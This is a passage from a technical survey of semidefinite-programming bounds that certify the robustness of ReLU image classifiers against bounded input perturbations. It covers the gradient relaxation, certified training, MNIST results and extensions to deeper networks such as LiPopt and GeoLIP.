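without the two cut-offs at zero. They call it tighter than the 2018 dual and give the matrix with diagonal $(1, -1)$ as an example. But a network's $M$ has a zero diagonal, and then the two minima are equal. The variant does help before the minimum is reached, since for any given $c$ it is never higher than the 2018 expression. If we add 1 to every entry of $(2, 3, 1, 1, 1)$, for instance, the 2018 bound rises from $2.518\,\epsilon$ to $3.25\,\epsilon$, while the variant stays at $2.518\,\epsilon$.

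Researchers still use eigenvalue forms for larger problems. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes one for the Lipschitz constants of deep networks, with the same optimal bound as the underlying semidefinite program.

### How accurate the eigenvalue has to be

Any multipliers can be used, but the eigenvalue for them must be computed accurately. An error of $\eta$ in $\lambda_{\max}$ changes the certificate by $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4} D \eta$. For the 500-unit digit network, $D = 1{,}285$, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the error is multiplied by about 32. To compute the margin to within 0.01, we need the eigenvalue to within about 0.0003.

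The direction of the error matters more than its size. The usual fast algorithm, the Lanczos method, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and finds the best eigenvector estimate among all combinations of the resulting vectors. *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (Urschel, 2020) gives the eigenvalue estimate as the maximum of $u^\top B u$ over the unit vectors of a subspace, whereas the true largest eigenvalue is the maximum over all unit vectors. Apart from rounding, any error in the Lanczos method therefore underestimates the largest eigenvalue and lowers the bound.

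This can produce a false certificate. In the two-unit example with $c = 0$, suppose the method starts from the vector $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. Multiplying by $M$ gives $(0, 0, 0, 1, -1)$, and multiplying again gives twice the starting vector, so the method never leaves the plane spanned by these two vectors. It finds the eigenvalue $\sqrt2$ and misses $\sqrt6$. The resulting "bound" of $\tfrac54\sqrt2\,\epsilon \approx 1.77\,\epsilon$ is less than the $2\epsilon$ that an attacker can reach.

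A random starting vector avoids this problem, but some underestimate remains after any limited number of steps. An older result by Kuczynski and Wozniakowski, which Urschel quotes, bounds the average error over starting vectors for any symmetric matrix of a given size. For 1,285 rows and 200 steps, the bound is about 0.2% of the distance between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The error in a single run can be larger.

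Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) therefore used Lanczos only while improving the multipliers when they solved a related dual for deeper networks in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*. For the final bound they computed a full eigendecomposition. On one image classifier this took five minutes, compared with about 0.1 seconds for Lanczos, and changed the bound by 0.14 on average. They consider the difference small, but the average gap between their certificate and the best attack was only 0.60. For a one-hidden-layer digit network, the matrix is small enough that a full decomposition takes little computation.

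Even a full decomposition contains rounding errors. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (Jansson, 2007) shows how to account for them. The method computes an approximate decomposition, uses interval arithmetic to bound how far it is from the actual matrix, and widens every eigenvalue by that bound. It also needs a limit on the size of the primal matrix, which the trace constraint provides here. This care is warranted because rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that refute the robustness claims of an exact verifier, and networks constructed so that an approximate verifier gives wrong results.

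### Training the network and the multipliers together

An ordinary classification loss widens the margins between the right class and the others, but it does not limit the allowance for an attack, $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4}\max_P \mathrm{trace}(MP)$. Adding this maximum to the loss as a penalty would limit it, but each gradient step would then require solving a semidefinite program for every pair of classes, which is far too slow.

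The dual removes the inner maximization. It turns the penalty into a minimum over $c$, which merges with the minimization over the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues train all of them at once:

$$\min_{W, V, c}\; \sum_n \ell(V, W; x_n, y_n) + \sum_{i \ne j} \lambda^{ij} \Big[ D\,\lambda_{\max}^+\big(M^{ij} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ij})\big) + \sum_k \max(c^{ij}_k, 0) \Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss on training image $x_n$ with label $y_n$, and $M^{ij}$ is the matrix $M$ for the output weights $v = V_i - V_j$. The numbers $\lambda^{ij}$ are the penalty strengths for each pair of classes, not eigenvalues. Each of the 45 pairs of classes adds a vector of 1,285 multipliers, for a total of about 58,000 extra parameters. The network has 397,000 weights.

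Computing the gradient requires only the unit top eigenvector $u$ of $M^{ij} - \mathrm{diag}(c^{ij})$. If the top eigenvalue and $c_k$ are positive, the derivative of the bracket with respect to $c_k$ is $1 - D u_k^2$. The matrix $D\,uu^\top$ is the $P$ that maximizes the objective for the current multipliers, and $D u_k^2$ is its $k$-th diagonal entry. Gradient descent therefore raises $c_k$ when that entry exceeds 1 and lowers it when the entry is below 1. In the two-unit example at $c = 0$, the diagonal entries are about $(1.67, 2.5, 0, 0.42, 0.42)$. The two that exceed 1 belong to the constant and to $t_1$, which also have the largest multipliers at the optimum.

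Lanczos suits this task because it only needs to multiply $M$ by vectors. Each product takes one multiplication by $W$, one by $W^\top$ and some elementwise products, about as much work as running the network forwards and backwards on one image. Lanczos can be slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close together. Raghunathan and colleagues report that it occasionally failed to converge for this reason, and they then used a full singular value decomposition instead.

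We expect close eigenvalues here. At the optimal $c$, every vector that makes up the optimal $P$ must be a top eigenvector. Unless the relaxation is tight, $P$ has rank two or more, so the top eigenvalue occurs at least twice. In the two-unit example, it occurs exactly twice.

With ten classes, each training step would require 45 top eigenvectors, one for each pair of classes. To save time, each step picks one class at random and computes gradients only for the nine pairs that contain it, so each pair comes up in one step out of five on average. Between those steps, the weights change while the pair's multipliers stay fixed, but recomputing the eigenvalue with the old multipliers still gives a valid bound for the new weights.

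The multipliers from training gave certificates very close to those from solving the semidefinite programs fully, so it was easy to track the network's certified robustness during training and adjust settings. The classification loss was the hinge loss, which is zero once the correct class's score leads the others by a fixed amount. The learning rate fell from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, by a factor of ten every 30 passes through the data.

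Raghunathan and colleagues first gave all class pairs the same penalty, $\lambda^{ij} = 0.05$, which led to reasonably good bounds. But some pairs were the worst for an image far more often than others. An image is certified only if the bound for its worst wrong class is below zero, so tightening the bound for a pair that is never the worst certifies no further images. They therefore multiplied each pair's penalty by the fraction of training images for which that pair was the worst, and updated these fractions every 20 passes over the training data. The network trained with weighted penalties had a better certificate and made fewer errors under PGD attack than the one trained with equal penalties.

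The penalty does not contain $\epsilon$, and the objective is not automatically an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For a hinge loss averaged over the images, it is an upper bound if $\lambda^{ij} \ge \epsilon/4$ for all pairs, because an attack can raise the loss on an image by at most the largest allowance. With smaller values of $\lambda^{ij}$, training may not account for some attacks, but the certificates computed for the finished network remain valid.

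### Why minimize an upper bound, and what it costs

Two small networks, the two-unit example and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1) - 1$, show why Raghunathan and colleagues prefer to minimize an upper bound rather than the loss under an attack. Both output 0 at the origin, but for $\epsilon$ at most 1, the first can rise to $2\epsilon$ within the input box and the second only to $\epsilon$. The Fast Gradient Sign Method finds the rise of $\epsilon$ in the second network but no rise in the first, so training against this attack would favor the first network, even if its output were 100 times larger. The certificates are $2.414\,\epsilon$ for the first and $\epsilon$ for the second, which rank the networks correctly.

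Minimizing an upper bound can also select the wrong network. The output of $2.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ can rise to $2.2\,\epsilon$, and its certificate is exactly that. The two-unit example has a lower true maximum but a larger certificate, so minimizing the certificate selects $2.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ instead. The true worst case of the selected network is still at most its own certificate, which is at most the certificate of every network it was preferred to. Minimizing an attack's loss does not guarantee any such limit on the true worst case.

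The greater problem is over-regularization. The optimizer can lower the penalty by making the network more robust or by making the bound less loose, and both restrict the weights. When the bound is very loose, much of the restriction only tightens the bound without making the network more robust, and the network fits the data less well. The gradient relaxation is especially prone to this because it adds the same allowance at every input, so a steep slope that helps to classify one image reduces the certified radius of all the others.

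Later work on deeper networks had the same problem with other relaxations. *Certified Training* (2022) attributes the poor accuracy of earlier methods to over-regularization from large approximation errors. Its method computes interval bounds for only a small, carefully chosen part of the input box. This reduced the errors and improved both ordinary and certified accuracy, but the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

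A tighter relaxation does not always give a better training objective. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) examined why training with interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation, often yields higher certified robustness than training with tighter ones. It found that the tighter relaxations gave losses that jump or vary sharply under small changes in the weights, which makes them hard to minimize. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts this explanation and smooths the loss to make it easier to minimize. The semidefinite penalty has no jumps, since the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix changes continuously with its entries. However, its gradient jumps where the largest eigenvalue is repeated, and optimizing the multipliers tends to lead to such points.

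Too little regularization is also harmful. *TAPS* (2023) combines interval bounds for the first part of a network with an attack on the rest, and varies how much the attack counts. Giving the attack more weight raised certified accuracy at first, then lowered it because the resulting networks were too hard to certify. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that at small $\epsilon$ the best certified networks were consistently the less regularized ones, but that at larger $\epsilon$ reducing regularization carelessly could hurt. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the best results come from losses that can be set anywhere between an attack's lower bound and a relaxation's upper bound.

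## What the bound certified on networks trained on handwritten digits

In January 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the gradient relaxation on MNIST networks with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. They also tried wider networks, which were hardly more accurate. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$.

### Five ways to train the same network

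They trained five networks of this size. One minimized only an ordinary classification loss. Two added a penalty on the weights, one using the Frobenius norm and the other the spectral norm. Another used adversarial training, with PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, three times as much as in the test. The last minimized the semidefinite penalty in its dual form. They tuned every network's settings by its error under a PGD attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the tuning did not favor networks with good certificates.

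The true worst-case error of a network lies between two measured error rates. The lower one is the error under attack, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after PGD with five random restarts. The upper one is the certified ceiling, the share of images without a certificate. Attacks on the hinge loss worked poorly, probably because its gradient is zero wherever the margin is wide enough, so PGD always maximized the cross-entropy loss, even against networks trained with the hinge loss.

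On all five networks, the gradient relaxation gave a tighter upper bound on the error than the spectral and Frobenius bounds did, but the gap between this bound and the error under attack varied a lot. The gap was fairly small for the network with the Frobenius penalty, though PGD made that network misclassify a large share of the images. The adversarially trained network had an error of only 11% under PGD, but its upper bound was far higher. Only the network trained on the relaxation's bound was robust and had an upper bound reasonably close to its error under attack.

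That network misclassified 4.2% of the images without any attack and about 15% under PGD (the paper gives 15% in one place and 16% in another). The bound certified that no allowed attack could raise the error above 35%. Out of 10,000 images, the network got about 420 wrong without an attack, and PGD caused roughly 1,100 more errors. About 6,500 had a certificate. For the remaining 2,000 or so, PGD found no change that caused an error, but the bound could not rule one out.

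Even this loose upper limit on the error was lower than the error PGD caused on either network trained with a norm penalty. So no attack within the box can cause as much error on the network trained on the bound as PGD caused on those two.

For a network that had not been trained on the bound, the semidefinite programming took eight hours, or an average of about three seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

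### Each method certifies only its own network

Wong and Kolter supplied a network of the same size trained on their linear-programming bound. Raghunathan and colleagues computed both ceilings for both networks:

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Ceiling from the gradient relaxation | Ceiling from the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient relaxation | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear program | 22% | 93% | 26% |

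Each bound is useful on the network trained with it but nearly useless on the other. On the network trained with the gradient relaxation, that relaxation proves that at least 65% of the images are safe, while the linear program certifies only about 1%.

Wong and Kolter reported a "robust error" of 26% for their small network. This figure was a certified upper limit on error, and the corresponding limit for the other network was 35%. Under the PGD attack, however, Wong and Kolter's network had the higher error of the two.

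To see why the bounds fail on each other's networks, we need to know how many hidden units switch, meaning that their sums can change sign within the input box. The linear program is exact for a unit that doesn't switch, because the ReLU is then a straight line over the whole range. If the sum can run from $-a$ to $b$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, the top edge of the enclosing triangle lies above the ReLU by up to

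$$\frac{ab}{a+b},$$

with the largest gap where the sum is zero. This only matters for units with a positive output weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker wants the unit's output to be low, and the lower edges of the triangle are the ReLU itself.

In their second paper, Raghunathan and colleagues found that on a typical input, 75% of the hidden units (about 375) switch in the network trained on the gradient relaxation, compared with 20% (about 100) in the network trained on the linear program. The errors of the individual triangles add up across these units.

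The training objectives probably caused this difference. The linear program's bound gets looser when units switch, so minimizing it pushes the hidden sums for the images away from zero. The semidefinite penalty depends only on the weights, so minimizing it doesn't directly have this effect.

The gradient relaxation fails on the other network for a different reason. It adds the same allowance at every input, so if a network is steep around inputs that look nothing like a digit, the bound loosens for every image, even if the network is nearly flat around all of the images.

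The two-unit example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, shows both effects. The table gives the largest rise in output at three inputs and the two bounds on each rise.

| Input | Units that switch | True rise | Linear program | Gradient relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | both | $2\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ | $2.414\epsilon$ |
| $(2\epsilon, 0)$ | none | $2\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $2.414\epsilon$ |
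| $(-2\epsilon, 0)$ | none | $0$ | $0$ | $2.414\epsilon$ |

The linear program is loose only at the origin, where both units switch and the gradient relaxation is the better bound.

On the network trained on the gradient relaxation, covering the whole input space seems to loosen the bound only slightly. Chen and colleagues sampled gradients of one class's score at 50,000 random points. The largest norm was 9.69 over a large region and 8.20, or 85% of that, within a single box of radius 0.1. I expect a much lower percentage for the network trained on the linear program, but the switching counts don't establish this.

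### How much of the 35% was real

The difference between the 35% ceiling and the 15% attack error could come from weaknesses in the network or from looseness in the bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents an exact solver that can narrow this gap, and later versions of the paper include the 2018 network. The solver assigns a yes-or-no variable to each switching unit and searches over combinations of these variables, discarding those that cannot contain an adversarial example. Given enough time, it finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none.

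With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the images (counting those already misclassified) and proved most of the others safe, which left an upper bound of 30.81% on the error rate. The gradient relaxation's upper bound was 34.77%. PGD reached 11.51% in the same test, so it missed at least 285 vulnerable images. PGD's figure is lower than the 15% from January 2018, probably because Tjeng and colleagues required pixels to stay between 0 and 1.

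The same requirement may explain why they counted fewer switching units, an average of 298 out of 500 (about 60%) instead of 75%. Even so, the solver took 312 seconds per image on this network, the longest of any MNIST network they tested. A convolutional network trained on the linear program had 4,804 hidden units, but only 121 of them switched, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues report that the gradient relaxation, which takes little computation, certifies 372 images on which their exact solver ran out of time. Adding these to the solver's own certificates lowers the upper bound on the error rate to about 27%. The ReLU relaxation of November 2018 lowered it to 20% on a sample of 1,000 images, so most of the gap between 15% and 35% came from the looseness of the gradient relaxation rather than from the network.

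At smaller $\epsilon$, more images can be certified. With their tighter relaxation, Chen and colleagues certified 90.2% of the test images at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 98.8% at $\epsilon = 0.01$. The 98.8% figure can exceed the network's accuracy of 95.8% because they certify that the predicted class cannot change, even if it is wrong. Their 67.6% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ may therefore also include misclassified images, and this difference in counting could explain part or all of the improvement over the original 65%.

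### Analyzing a network and training one

The gradient relaxation did poorly at analyzing networks that someone else had trained. Its high upper bound on the adversarially trained network's error evidently came from a loose bound and not from a fragile network. Exact results from Tjeng and colleagues support this reading. They studied a similar adversarially trained network, with two hidden layers of 200 units each, and determined for every test image whether an allowed change could cause a misclassification. The true worst-case error at $\epsilon = 0.1$ was 9.74%, close to the 9.03% that PGD found.

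Other fast bounds had the same weakness. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small networks with ordinary training, the largest radius that any of several linear bounds could certify was less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The case for training on the bound is stronger. The bound was nearly uninformative for other robust networks, but it certified 65% of the images for the network trained on it. That network also held up well against the Carlini–Wagner attack and the Fast Gradient Sign Method, neither of which was used in its training. But the same exact results weaken the case for this particular bound. The adversarially trained network with two hidden layers had about the same error on ordinary images as the network trained on the gradient relaxation (4.0% against 4.2%), and its worst-case error was below 14.36%, the lowest possible for the latter. For a network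 small enough for an exact solver, adversarial training followed by exact verification gave the better guarantee.

Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the best networks mostly to depth. A larger convolutional network from other researchers had a worst observed error of 11% at $\epsilon = 0.3$, while adversarial training on their own one-hidden-layer architecture reached 11% only at the much easier $\epsilon = 0.1$. That was not far below the 16% of the network trained on the bound. These are errors under attack, so they are little help in judging how loose the certificate is, but they suggest that one hidden layer limits robustness regardless of how the network is trained. Wong and Kolter soon certified an error of at most 5.82% for a convolutional network at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

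Networks that withstand attacks but can't be certified remain common. *CTBENCH* includes a seven-layer convolutional network trained with PGD that withstands attack on 98.97% of the MNIST test images at $\epsilon = 0.1$, yet a modern verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a certified error of 1.47% at this $\epsilon$ for the same architecture when trained for certification.

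## Why the construction stops at one hidden layer

The gradient relaxation handles only one hidden layer, and the obstacle to extending it already appears with two. In January 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues wrote that they were extending it to deeper networks. By November, they described it as restricted to one hidden layer and proposed a different relaxation.

### Slopes of different layers multiply

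A network with two hidden layers computes $f(x) = v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x))$. Let $s$ be the slopes of the first hidden layer and $r$ those of the second, all in their original range from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla f = W_1^\top \mathrm{diag}(s)\, W_2^\top \mathrm{diag}(r)\, v,$$

and the sign vector $t$ turns the largest $\ell_1$ norm into

$$\max_{t,\,s,\,r}\; \sum_{i,j,k} (W_1)_{ji}\,(W_2)_{kj}\,v_k\;\, t_i\, s_j\, r_k .$$

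Each term belongs to one path through the network, from input $i$ through units $j$ and $k$ to the output. It contains three variables, but an entry of $yy^\top$ with $y = (1, t, s, r)$ contains at most two.

No choice of $M$ avoids this. If every variable except $t_i$, $s_j$ and $r_k$ is zero, the objective is $c\, t_i s_j r_k$ for some coefficient $c$. Since $t_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ and each slope is $1$ or $0$, there are eight combinations. We add the objective's values at all eight, using a plus sign when all three variables are $1$ and reversing the sign whenever one variable changes. This sum is zero for any quadratic expression, but it is $2c$ for the objective. With $L$ hidden layers, each term has $L$ slopes and one sign, so the degree is $L + 1$.

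The two-unit example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at the origin, shows how little it takes to cause the problem. Its output is never negative, so passing it through one more ReLU changes nothing, and the true maximum is still $2\epsilon$. But the network now has a second hidden layer with a single unit, and the objective becomes

$$r\,\big[\,t_1(s_1+s_2) + t_2(s_1-s_2)\,\big],$$

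which is cubic.

For any fixed $r$, the gradient is that of a one-hidden-layer network with output weights $W_2^\top \mathrm{diag}(r)\,v$, and the gradient relaxation applies. The best $r$ consists of zeros and ones, so trying every pattern would work in principle, but with 500 units in the second layer this would require solving $2^{500}$ semidefinite programs.

### A new variable for every product

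Latorre and colleagues say it is a common misconception that the construction is restricted to one hidden layer. They use the standard remedy of introducing a variable $q_{jk}$ for each product $s_j r_k$, which turns the cubic term into $t_i q_{jk}$, a product of two variables. The lifted matrix gets an extra row and column for each $q_{jk}$. A linear constraint keeps the new variables consistent with the old ones by requiring the entry for $1 \cdot q_{jk}$ to equal the entry for $s_j \cdot r_k$.

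The consistency constraints are essential. Take the ramp $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ again and compute its absolute value with two more units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$. The gradient is

$$(s_1 - s_2)(r_1 - r_2) = s_1r_1 - s_1r_2 - s_2r_1 + s_2r_2,$$

which is at most 1. If the four products could vary independently between 0 and 1, the bound would be 2, because two paths could be open while the other two, through the same units, were closed.

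Latorre and colleagues are right that the method extends to deeper networks in principle, but the programs become very large. Two hidden layers of 500 units need 250,000 product variables. With 784 inputs, the matrix has 251,785 rows and about 32 billion distinct entries, compared with 826,255 entries for one hidden layer. Storing each distinct entry once in double precision would take about 250 gigabytes. A third layer of 500 units makes the objective quartic, and pairing its slopes with the signs $t_i$ adds 392,000 variables.

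A product needs a variable only if a nonzero weight connects its two units, so sparse networks are easier.

### Certificates of higher degree

LiPopt, the main proposal of Latorre and colleagues, works with the polynomial directly. To prove that a polynomial $p$ never exceeds $\lambda$ when all its variables lie between 0 and 1, it is enough to write $\lambda - p$ as a sum of products of factors $x_j$ and $1 - x_j$ with nonnegative coefficients, since no such product can be negative. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations, so a linear program can find the smallest $\lambda$ for which such a sum exists.

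In the two-unit example, let $p = t_1(s_1+s_2) + t_2(s_1-s_2)$. The signs run from $-1$ to $1$, so their factors are $1 + t_i$ and $1 - t_i$. Multiplying out confirms that

$$2 - p = (1-t_1)\,s_1 + (1-t_1)\,s_2 + (1+t_2)(1-s_1) + (1-t_2)(1-s_2).$$

This proves the exact bound, $2\epsilon$, while the gradient relaxation gives $2.414\,\epsilon$. On the trained one-hidden-layer digit classifiers, LiPopt gave the looser bounds.

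With the extra ReLU, the polynomial is $rp$. No sum of products with two factors can equal $2 - rp$, which has cubic terms. Three factors suffice:

$$2 - rp = 2\,(1-r) + r\,(2-p),$$

where we replace $2 - p$ with the four products above. In general, the number of factors allowed, which is the degree of the certificate, must be at least the degree of the polynomial, $L + 1$. Below that, LiPopt gives no bound at all. Above it, the bounds can only improve, and for fully connected networks they converge to the maximum of the polynomial.

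The number of products grows quickly with the degree. For 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 100 units, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. They reduce these numbers by dropping products of variables that the network's connections never bring together, but a fully connected network has few such products. This explains the projected 200 hours at degree 3 for 8 hidden units. Networks with two hidden layers need at least degree 3, and Wang and colleagues could not get a LiPopt bound for any of their deeper networks.

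On sparse networks, the method does work beyond one hidden layer. Latorre and colleagues trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. They then bounded the steepest gradient of the score for one class:

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at 50,000 sampled points (lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 |
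| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite program with product variables | 98.8 |
| Product of the layers' norms | 691.5 |

The degree-4 bound is at most 5% too high, and the semidefinite program's bound is within 18%. These are good bounds for two hidden layers, but they depend on the pruning. Chen and colleagues used semidefinite programs to build a similar sequence of increasingly tight bounds for deep ReLU networks. They report that this sequence sometimes gave better bounds than the linear programs in less time.

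### One inequality per unit

Wang and colleagues avoid the high degree by not multiplying the slopes in the first place. They keep the change in each hidden unit's output as a variable. If the sum inside a unit changes by $\delta_u$, its output changes by $\delta_z = \sigma\,\delta_u$ for some slope $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, which is the fact behind the derivative-free proof of the quadratic bound. The slope disappears if we write this as

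$$\delta_z\,(\delta_z - \delta_u) \le 0 .$$

The two statements are equivalent. If $\delta_u \neq 0$, dividing the inequality by $\delta_u^2$ gives $\sigma(\sigma - 1) \le 0$, which holds exactly when $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, inclusive. If $\delta_u = 0$, the inequality implies $\delta_z = 0$.

The sum inside a unit is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the inequality contains only products of two variables, whichever layer the unit is in. The objective, the change in the network's output, is linear. Before any relaxation, its maximum equals that of the polynomial in $t$, $s$ and $r$. The lifted matrix has one row per input, one per hidden unit and one for the constant. For two layers of 500 units and 784 inputs, that is 1,785 rows instead of 251,785.

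With one hidden layer, this program and the gradient relaxation gave the same values on all five of the classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained. They present this agreement as an experimental result for the input box, but a short calculation proves it. As before, let the vectors $p_i$ stand for the changes in the inputs, divided by $\epsilon$, and $q_0$ for the constant. The change in sum $j$ is then $u_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\, p_i$. The inequality becomes $z_j \cdot (z_j - u_j) \le 0$, which confines the vector $z_j$ to the ball with $u_j$ as a diameter. The largest contribution of unit $j$ to the output is therefore

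$$\max_{z_j}\; v_j\; q_0 \cdot z_j \;=\; \tfrac12\big(v_j\; q_0 \cdot u_j + |v_j|\,\|u_j\|\big).$$

In the gradient relaxation, unit $j$ contributes $\tfrac12 v_j\,(q_0 + q_j)\cdot u_j$, and the best unit vector $q_j$ gives the same expression.

Both programs therefore give $(1+\sqrt2)\,\epsilon$ for the two-unit example. When we add the extra ReLU, the gradient relaxation no longer applies, but the new program still gives $(1+\sqrt2)\,\epsilon$. The vector for the added unit lies in the ball with $z_1 + z_2$ as a diameter, so it cannot be longer than $z_1 + z_2$, whose length is at most

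$$\tfrac12\big(\|u_1+u_2\| + \|u_1\| + \|u_2\|\big) \le 1 + \sqrt2 .$$

The construction is limited to one hidden layer because it encodes the problem in slopes, not because it uses semidefinite programming. The semidefinite ReLU relaxation of November 2018 encodes the units' outputs instead of their changes, and it extends to any number of layers.

Before Wang and colleagues, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used the per-unit inequality in a method called LipSDP, which measures input changes by Euclidean length. Converting a LipSDP bound to the input box multiplies it by $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for a digit image. Latorre and colleagues found the converted bounds for random one-hidden-layer networks too large to fit on their plots. Wang and colleagues instead add the box constraints, $\delta_{x_i}^2 \le \epsilon^2$, to the program.

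LipSDP also had a variant with constraints that link different units. Wang and colleagues cite later work showing that this variant can return values that are not upper bounds. The per-unit version is sound because each of its constraints holds for every change an attacker can cause.

### Bounds for up to seven hidden layers

Wang and colleagues ran their tool, GeoLIP, on digit classifiers with 64 units in every hidden layer. The table gives results for the score of one class, with the one-hidden-layer network of the same width for comparison. (They count layers of weights, so their 3-layer network has two hidden layers.)

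| Hidden layers | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | Ratio | Product of norms | GeoLIP's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253.89 | 287.60 | 1.13 | 1,208 | 93 s |
| 2 | 311.88 | 529.42 | 1.70 | 9,024 | 121 s |
| 6 | 1,168.8 | 5,156.5 | 4.41 | 14 million | 284 s |
| 7 | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | 7.37 | 82 million | 330 s |

For a network with seven hidden layers, GeoLIP's bound is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product of the layers' norms, the only other upper bound Wang and colleagues could compute. But it is also more than seven times the steepest gradient found by sampling, so a radius certified with it could be as little as a seventh of the radius that the true steepest gradient would give.

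The ratio does not show how much of this is due to the semidefinite program. Random inputs may miss the steepest regions of a deep network. The free slopes may also loosen the bound more as depth increases, since they allow combinations of active units across layers that no input produces. Wang and colleagues say they do not know how large this second effect is.

The running times rose only about 3.5-fold from one hidden layer to seven, but these layers are narrow. According to *ECLipsE* (2024), the LipSDP program requires significantly more computation as depth grows. *ECLipsE* breaks this large program into a sequence of smaller computations, one layer at a time. Its fastest version uses a closed formula and solves no semidefinite program.

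### What happens to the guarantee

For one hidden layer, Grothendieck's constant $K_G$ limits how much the lifting can increase the bound. With two hidden layers, the coefficients form a three-dimensional tensor instead of a matrix. In 2022, Wang and colleagues related the cubic maximum to this tensor's cut norm. They cited as an open problem whether any efficient algorithm can approximate the cut norm of every tensor within a constant factor.

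For arbitrary tensors, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor unless P = NP. Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization*, point out that a 2001 hardness result rules out constant factors for maximizing cubic polynomials over signs. They also note that splitting the variables into three separate groups, like $t$, $s$ and $r$, changes the optimum by only a constant factor. The best factor they know how to guarantee in polynomial time is about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ for $n$ variables.

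Beyond ruling out a constant factor, the factor may have to grow polynomially with the tensor's size. Tang, Han and Zhang (2026), in *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation*, start from a conjecture that no fast test can detect a certain weak signal hidden in a random tensor. If the conjecture holds, the factor for a tensor of size $p \times p \times p$ must grow roughly like $p^{1/4}$. The best known method guarantees a factor of order $p^{1/2}$.

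However, a network's tensor has more structure than an arbitrary one. For a fixed unit $j$ in the first hidden layer, the coefficient $(W_1)_{ji}(W_2)_{kj}v_k$ is the product of a factor that depends only on $i$ and one that depends only on $k$. Wang and colleagues noticed this structure but had no theoretical technique for exploiting it, and left open whether GeoLIP has a guarantee that is independent of the network.

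A guarantee that holds for all depths is impossible. Take $g(a, b) = |a+b| + |a-b| = 2\max(|a|,|b|)$, the four-unit network on which the gradient relaxation is too high by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and feed two copies of it into a third:

$$f(x) = g\big(g(x_1,x_2),\; g(x_3,x_4)\big) = 4\max_i |x_i| .$$

The true maximum over the box around the origin is $4\epsilon$, and free slopes do not raise it. In the per-unit relaxation, each $|u|$ is a pair of units, whose vectors may be $\tfrac12(u + \|u\|w)$ and $\tfrac12(-u + \|u\|w)$ for any unit vector $w$. Their sum is $\|u\|w$, which can point in any direction. Each inner copy of $g$ can therefore output a vector of length $2\sqrt2$ in an independently chosen direction. If the two outputs are perpendicular, their sum and difference both have length 4, and the relaxation gives $8\epsilon$.

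With two hidden layers, the relaxation's bound is twice the true maximum, and this ratio already exceeds $K_G \approx 1.78$. Each further level of copies multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt2$, so it reaches $2^{L/2}$ with $L$ hidden layers.

For any given depth, though, a guarantee does survive. The vector of each unit is at most as long as the vector of its sum. Applying Grothendieck's inequality to the last hidden layer replaces that layer's vectors with signs at a cost of at most $K_G$, and leaves a problem of the same kind with one layer fewer. Repeating this for every layer costs at most $K_G^L$. The signs then act as slopes of $1$ or $-1$. Writing each one as the difference of two slopes between 0 and 1 costs at most another factor of 2 per layer, so the relaxation never exceeds the free-slope maximum by more than a factor of

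$$(2K_G)^L \approx 3.56^L .$$

This factor depends on the number of hidden layers but not on their width or weights. It is about 13 for two hidden layers and about 7,200 for seven, so the guarantee is weak. The measured ratio for seven hidden layers was 7.37.

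## Encoding each ReLU by quadratic constraints instead

In November 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues published a second semidefinite relaxation, which we call the ReLU relaxation. It doesn't use the gradient. Its variables are the input and the outputs of the hidden units, so it describes what the network computes at a point in the box.

### Three conditions that define a ReLU

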